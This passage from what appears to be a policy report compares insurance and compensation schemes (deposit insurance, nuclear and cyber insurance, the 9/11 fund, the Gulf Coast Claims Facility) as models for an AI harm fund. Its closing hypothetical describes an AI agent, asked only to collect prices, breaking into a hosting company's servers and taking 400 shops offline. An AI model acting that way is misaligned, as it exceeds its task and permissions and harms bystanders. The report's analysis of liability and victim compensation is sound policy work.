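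Insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. According to Trout, in the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the government's latest estimate was once in 20,000. In a fleet of 94 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean an incident about every four years, and the government's about every two centuries. The insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly right even though they had very little data, which is some evidence that insurers can price the risk of a new technology before it has a long record of accidents.

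Serious safety incidents at US nuclear plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, "in no small part thanks to insurers," in Trout's view. That may be true, but the evidence doesn't separate the insurers' effect from the effects of strict federal regulation and operators' strong memory of Three Mile Island. Every plant has the same liability insurer, so there are no uninsured American reactors for comparison.

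### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the least encouraging precedent and probably the most relevant, because it covers similar losses in a similarly fast-moving field. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers have tried for more than two decades to improve their customers' security, with little success.

They explain that most insurers assess a company with a long questionnaire, which might show that it encrypts its data but not that it does so badly. Better inspections cost money and annoy customers, who can go to a less demanding competitor. Insurers therefore set most premiums by revenue and industry. A company that spends $1 million on better security may pay the same premium as before, so the insurer gets most of the financial benefit.

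Insurers also lack good evidence about which precautions work. Companies historically did not have to report most attacks, and even an insurer's own claims files can be incomplete. The lawyers whom insurers send to manage an incident sometimes avoid recording which safeguards were missing, because a plaintiff could use that record. This lowers the customer's risk of losing a lawsuit, but it also means the customer learns less about preventing the next attack.

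Past claims were a poor guide to future losses. Insurers did not anticipate the 2019 and 2020 surge in ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums to catch up. A careful company whose premium triples because of attacks on others learns little from the increase about its own security.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder. If an attacker uses an AI tool to find a flaw and write the malicious code, the victim and the insurer might never learn that AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough to produce good data.

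Trout replies that cyber insurers have started to learn. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies, and most agree on a few basic requirements, including two-factor authentication. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, so insurers must be pricing it about right overall.

The last argument is sound but limited, because profits are weak evidence of better security. An insurer can make money from badly protected customers if it charges them enough. Evidence that insured firms suffer fewer break-ins than similar uninsured firms would be much more persuasive, but neither side provides it. Schwarcz and Wolff explain convincingly why the effect should be small, but they do not measure it.

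The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both want governments to require companies to disclose their safeguards, and both accept that insurers sometimes protect a customer from liability without making anyone safer. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should collect incident data themselves, because waiting for insurers to collect it in cybersecurity wasted about twenty years.

Many insurers currently make no attempt to improve AI safety. They exclude AI risks instead of setting standards for covering them, which CSIS calls "regulating by withdrawal." A compulsory fund could not withdraw, and it would not lose members to competitors that asked fewer questions. It could therefore ask for much better information than cyber insurers do, but whether it did would depend on its staff and on how hard developers lobbied against it.

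### What separated the better results from the worse

Charging riskier members more seems to improve safety, although the evidence is limited. Small adjustments do little. In Kansas, a bank with $100,000 of insured deposits and $10,000 of capital paid a premium of $45 a year. Adding $5,000 of capital would have made the bank much safer but saved it only $2.50 a year, too little to persuade its owners to raise the money.

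Workers' compensation provides a better test because large employers' premiums closely follow their own claims, while small employers pay close to their industry's average. John Ruser's 1985 article *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* found that higher benefits led to more reported injuries, but less so in industries with larger firms, as one would expect if employers took more care when they paid for their own accidents.

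Another explanation is that large firms with claims-based premiums fight claims harder or discourage workers from reporting injuries. Deaths are hard to hide, which is one reason to trust studies of fatalities more than studies of injuries. Nearly all the harm AI agents have done so far is easier to hide than a death.

Safety also seems to depend on leaving part of the loss with the responsible firm. Kane and Demirguc-Kunt report that depositors watch their banks more closely when they must bear a share of any loss. The two liability reforms roughly fit this pattern. Workplace deaths outside the mines appear to have fallen after workers' compensation made employers pay for more accidents, while traffic deaths either rose or did not change after no-fault car insurance made drivers pay for fewer.

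But a firm can reduce the amount it stands to lose. A bank's owners lose their capital before the fund pays anything, so capital works as a retention, and insured banks responded by holding less of it. An AI developer could do the same by paying out its cash to shareholders or borrowing more. The developer should therefore have to set aside the retention or have a bank guarantee it, rather than rely on whatever it owns on the day of the disaster.

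The best-supported safeguard is inspectors with the power to act. The study of 96 countries tested supervision directly and found that, before the crisis, deposit insurance did no clear harm where supervisors were strong. Kansas had examiners too, but during the worst years the state let weak and insolvent banks stay open, and there is no record that any of them recovered. The nuclear industry's inspectors could get a chief executive removed, while cyber insurers mostly just send a questionnaire.

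These features tend to occur together, so it is hard to separate their effects. A country that can train good bank examiners can probably also calculate sensible premiums and enforce its laws. If an AI fund had to start with only one of the three, the evidence slightly favors inspectors, partly because the fund can't set contributions accurately without them.

No study yet measures how pooling losses affects AI developers, because no such pool exists. Deployers would be better subjects, since there are too few leading developers to compare. A government could bring deployers into a fund in stages, with hospitals joining one year and retailers the next, so that researchers could compare the agents of firms that had joined with those of firms still waiting. Nebraska and South Dakota provided that kind of comparison by accident.

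## How quickly victims are paid

Erdélyi and Erdélyi, like Haykel, expect AI funds to pay sooner than courts do. Existing schemes take anything from a few days to several years, although their clocks start and stop at different points:

| Scheme | Time | What the clock measures | Running costs per $100 that victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deposit insurance | Goal of two business days | Bank's failure to payment | No comparable figure |
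| International deposit insurance standard | Seven working days for most depositors | Bank's failure to payment | None set |
| National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) | Typically two to three years | Petition to decision | $45 for claimants' legal costs alone (fiscal 2025) |
| Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) | No average found; 46 percent of claims undecided in June 2026 | Claim to decision | No figure found |
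| September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, 2001 to 2004 | Average of 261 days | Claim form to confirmed payment | $1.20 |
| Gulf Coast Claims Facility | Promised 24 hours, or seven days for complex businesses, but missed both | Complete claim to first evaluation | No total found |
| Medical malpractice claims | Average of five years | Injury to end of case | About $83 |

Most of these schemes report averages or targets instead of medians, and a few very old cases can pull an average up. Federal courts do publish a median, which is roughly three years from filing to trial in civil cases, but most cases end before trial.

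The malpractice figures come from a 2006 study by David Studdert and colleagues of 1,452 claims. For every dollar of compensation, lawyers and other litigation costs came to 54 cents. Victims paid 35 cents of that out of their compensation and kept 65 cents, so the total costs equaled 83 percent of what victims kept. Malpractice cases need expensive experts, so a simple car crash claim should cost less to settle.

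The September 11th fund looks very cheap by comparison. Feinberg, Biros and colleagues' *Final Report* puts its costs at 1.2 percent of the $7.05 billion it awarded. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, and his law firm also gave more than 19,000 hours of free work, which would have raised the figure to about 1.3 percent if billed. But the average award was nearly $1.3 million, and the fund spent about $15,000 per award. Spending that much would be unreasonable for a fund whose typical victim had lost $10,000.

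### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The nuclear insurers' representatives arrived the next day and opened an office on March 31, according to the American Nuclear Society. They paid out almost $12,000 on their first day of business. By April 2, five days after the accident, they had advanced money to 2,400 people.

The insurers could pay this quickly because they assessed almost nothing. A household qualified if it lived within five miles of the reactor and included a pregnant woman or a child below school age, the people the governor had advised to leave. The insurers paid set daily amounts, such as $80 for a couple in a motel or $30 for an adult staying with relatives. They advanced five days' money, then paid two more installments of three days each. They asked families to return any unspent money, and several thousand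 dollars came back, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Local businesses waited much longer. By late June, 65 had claimed for lost trade, including restaurants, motels and a speedway that had canceled a race. The insurers had paid none of them, partly because a federal magistrate had asked the insurers in May to hold off. The insurers later settled a class action over economic losses.

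The injury claims took longest. In February 1985, nearly six years after the Three Mile Island accident, a judge approved settlements worth $3.3 million in 19 cases, including $1,095,000 for a five-year-old boy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island settlements total $3.3 million* reports that insurers had already settled about 250 other claims. About 2,000 people continued to pursue claims. A federal judge rejected their claims in 1996 for lack of evidence that they had received enough radiation to make them ill. An appeals court revived most of the claims in 1999, and the litigation ended in 2003.

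The quick payments to evacuees came to about $1.2 million, less than 2 percent of the $71 million the insurers eventually spent on claims and litigation, but this was the money families needed that week. American Nuclear Insurers (2019) still plans to start helping evacuees within one to three days of an emergency, in some cases at set daily rates.

### The Gulf Coast Claims Facility

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of April 2010, BP agreed to set aside $20 billion, and Feinberg took charge of paying people and businesses that had lost income. His Gulf Coast Claims Facility opened on August 23. A week later it had paid 1,935 emergency claims and had 29,289 under review, according to Insurance Journal (2010). Feinberg admitted in September that the facility could not meet its deadlines.

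The US Justice Department later commissioned an audit, BDO Consulting's *Independent Evaluation of the Gulf Coast Claims Facility* (2012), which describes four kinds of payment:

| Payment | Amount | Proof required | Right to sue BP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Losses in the first six months, with a minimum of $1,000 | Basic records | Kept |
| Quick | $5,000 for a person or $25,000 for a business | An earlier payment from the facility | Given up |
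| Interim | Past losses, normally no more than once a quarter | Fuller records | Kept |
| Final | Past losses and an estimate of future ones | Fuller records | Given up |

The emergency phase was a success if judged by the amount of money paid. The facility received more than 475,000 emergency claims in about three months, and two contractors at times had over 3,400 people working on them. In October alone, the facility paid out more than $840 million.

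The quick payment was more controversial. Feinberg announced it on December 13, 2010, but the facility did not start assessing interim and final claims until February 18. A shrimper short of money in January could take $5,000 and give up any further claim, or wait without knowing how long. Claims Journal's *BP Oil Spill Fund Pays $43 Million in ‘Quick Pay’ Claims* (2010) reports that the attorneys general of Mississippi and other Gulf states urged people to consider final offers carefully because nobody knew how soon the Gulf would recover. The *Deepwater Horizon* page of the Florida Attorney General's Office also directed claimants to a notice about the rights they would lose.

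By August 2011, quick payments had reached $1.21 billion, compared with $901 million in final payments and $297 million in interim ones (Insurance Journal (2011)). An extra $5,000 was a good deal for someone whose losses had ended, but a hotel whose bookings stayed low for three years may have given up far more than the $25,000 it received.

People who accepted money from the September 11th fund also gave up the right to sue, and 97 percent of the families of those killed joined it. But the fund published tables of likely awards and offered to meet with them before they committed. The families also had less to gain in court, because Congress had capped the airlines' liability at their insurance. The Gulf facility did arrange free legal help, starting two days after Feinberg announced the quick payment.

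Claimants also complained that neighbors and colleagues with similar losses received different amounts. Some of these differences were fair, since one colleague might have earned more in 2008, but others came from changes to the rules. From March 2011, employees qualified automatically if the facility had already accepted their employer's claim, but the facility did not reopen the cases of colleagues it had rejected earlier. Late that year it wrote to 89,361 rejected claimants that they could file again, and by the following March only 5.9 percent had done so.

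BDO Consulting's audit found that the facility generally followed its own rules. Because of the audit, the facility offered $64 million, about 1 percent of the $6.2 billion it had paid, to almost 7,300 claimants it had underpaid or wrongly rejected. About 2,600 other wrongly rejected claimants got nothing because their files did not show how much they had lost. The facility also changed its rules midway without applying the changes to old claims, which seems to have made the results look arbitrary at least as much as clerical mistakes did.

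The facility's total running costs are unclear. BP paid Feinberg's firm $1.25 million a month, according to ProgramBusiness' *BP Paid Out 5 Billion Over the Past Year to Claimants*, but that excludes the cost of the thousands of people who processed claims. A court later ordered BP to pay $130 million in operating costs for the program that replaced the facility (Insurance Journal's *BP Ordered to Pay $130M Operating Costs of Gulf Oil Spill Claims* (2013)).

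### What makes payment fast or slow

Good records probably do the most to speed up payment. A failed bank's books already list what it owes each depositor, so most insured depositors do not need to file a claim. The September 11th fund took an average of 186 days to decide on an award after receiving a claim form, spending 128 of them getting the file substantially complete and the other 58 reaching a decision. Large employers helped by sending pay records and proof that the victims had been at work, and the average fell to 114 days in the fund's last months.

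Congress reopened the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund in 2011 for people who became ill after the attacks, and those claims are much harder to document. The fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts about 900 new claims a month, from people who must prove where they were more than two decades ago. The fund has asked employers, unions and a volunteer fire company for lists of who was there. By its second annual report, it had paid only $27 million, less than 1 percent of its money (ISHN). Even now, quality checks can add several weeks between the review of a claim and the award letter, according to the fund's *VCF Program Statistics* (2026).

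Fixed amounts speed up the first payment because nobody has to value each loss beforehand. The original September 11th fund gave advances of $50,000 for a death and $25,000 for a serious injury, and settled the full award later. Only 236 claimants took an advance, perhaps because charities and life insurance had already helped many families.

A scheme also needs enough money to pay what it has promised. Congress set no limit on the original September 11th fund, but it capped the reopened one. In February 2019 the reopened fund, which was running short, announced cuts of 50 to 70 percent to awards it had not yet made. Congress then gave it permanent funding.

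Disputes about causation delay payment, as they did for injury claims after Three Mile Island and still do in the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP). Valuing each loss individually also takes time, though extra staff can offset much of the delay. The September 11th fund held hearings on about half of its claims and still finished within 33 months because it had 80 hearing officers. The VICP has eight special masters for about 3,400 undecided petitions, or more than 400 each.

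### Accuracy and fraud

A fund could pay very quickly if it accepted claims without checking them. The Gulf facility came close to doing this for a few weeks in the autumn of 2010. If claimants supplied some financial records from before the spill, it paid the higher of the loss they claimed and the loss it calculated, up to $50,000 for a person and $200,000 for a business. By mid-October it had switched to paying the lower of the claimed and calculated losses.

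Paying people on their word can be expensive. During the pandemic, many US states paid unemployment benefits to people who had only certified that they were eligible. GAO, Congress's auditor, later estimated that $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of the total, was lost to fraud.

AI makes this kind of fraud easier. One person could use it to invent a thousand small firms, each with plausible invoices, bank statements and server logs. Suppose that an AI fund receives 10,000 genuine claims and 40,000 false ones after a well-publicized incident, each for $5,000. It could choose between two checks:

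| | Two-day check | Sixty-day check |
|---|---|---|
| False claims it catches | 95 percent | 99.5 percent |
| False claims the fund pays | 2,000 ($10 million) | 200 ($1 million) |
| Genuine claims it wrongly rejects | 200 | 500 |

The longer check rejects more genuine claims because it requires more documents, which some honest owners cannot find. The Gulf facility had this problem when it required some claimants to produce a document, made at the time, linking their loss to the spill. Only 2.8 percent of those individuals and 11.3 percent of those businesses could. In the invented example, the sixty-day check saves $9 million, but 300 more victims get nothing and the other 9,500 wait about two months longer.

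A fund could partly avoid choosing between speed and fraud prevention by collecting records directly from outside companies. A claimant can fake a log from its own computer, but would find it much harder to plant a matching entry in the files of the agent's developer or a hosting company. Card companies can confirm that a shop had customers before the incident. The September 11th fund was both faster and harder to cheat when employers sent it their payroll data.

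Some fraud would still get through, and some might involve the fund's own staff. The administrator of the Gulf facility's successor investigated allegations that a former worker had sent claimants to lawyers in return for a share of their payments. A fund could limit its losses by paying small sums quickly and large sums only after a slower review.

### One claim through an AI fund

Suppose a shop in Ohio sells bicycle parts online, and its website runs on the servers of a small hosting company. In June, an AI agent breaks into those servers, and the hosting company shuts them down to contain the damage. The shop and 399 others are offline for nine days.

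On day 3, the owner notifies the fund on a short form that asks for the shop's tax number, bank account, hosting company and the time the site went down. The fund opens a single file for all 400 shops.

The next day it asks the hosting company for its logs. It sends the times and network addresses in them to every developer and cloud company that contributes to the fund. These contributors have ten days to search their records and must not delete anything relevant.

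The fund makes an interim payment on day 6. By then the hosting company has confirmed that the shop is a customer and that the commands on its servers looked like an agent's, and a card company has confirmed the shop's usual sales. The fund's schedule allows $500 a day for a shop of this size, so the owner gets $3,000, and another $1,500 once the site is back. She does not give up any rights by accepting the money. If the intruder turns out to be human, she keeps the money unless she lied. If the fund is wrong about all 400 shops, it loses at most $1.8 million.

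On day 20, the fund makes its causation finding. One developer's records match the hosting company's logs and show that the agent belonged to a marketing firm, which had asked it to collect prices. The finding covers every shop, so the owner only has to show that the shutdown took her site offline. Without a match, the fund would have had only the hosting company's logs, and the finding might have taken months.

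The fund waits 30 days after the site returns before it calculates the final award, because some customers will place their orders late. It uses a method like the Gulf facility's. The shop sold $750,000 of parts last year and normally makes 12 percent of its sales in June, or $3,000 a day:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected sales over nine days | $27,000 |
| Less sales made by telephone | −$3,000 |
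| Less orders that customers placed late | −$5,000 |
| Lost sales | $19,000 |
| Lost profit, at 40 percent of lost sales | $7,600 |
| Bill for a temporary website | $1,400 |
| Award | $9,000 |

The fund pays only 40 percent of the lost sales because the shop did not have to buy or ship the parts it failed to sell. On day 45 the owner receives $4,500, which is the award minus the interim payments.

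She appeals because a local race should have made this June busier than last year's. She has emails from customers who canceled $5,000 worth of orders for the race. An independent reviewer accepts them and adds 40 percent of that amount, $2,000, which arrives on day 75. The appeal does not delay the $9,000, since the fund pays whatever is not in dispute. Claimants in the Gulf facility's emergency phase could not appeal.

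The fund takes much longer to recover money from the companies involved than to pay the shops. It has paid the 400 shops an average of $8,000 each, or $3.2 million in total. It then takes over their claims and pursues them without involving the shop owner. The marketing firm's insurer pays its policy limit of $1 million. The developer denies that its safeguards were careless and settles two years later for $1.2 million. Members' contributions cover the remaining $1 million.

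If the investigation costs $200,000 and each claim costs another $300 to process, the fund spends $320,000 before recourse, or 10 percent of what it pays the shops. But if the agent had taken only the bicycle shop offline, the same investigation would have cost about 18 times the award. The fund would have needed a much cheaper investigation and had to accept sometimes paying the wrong people.
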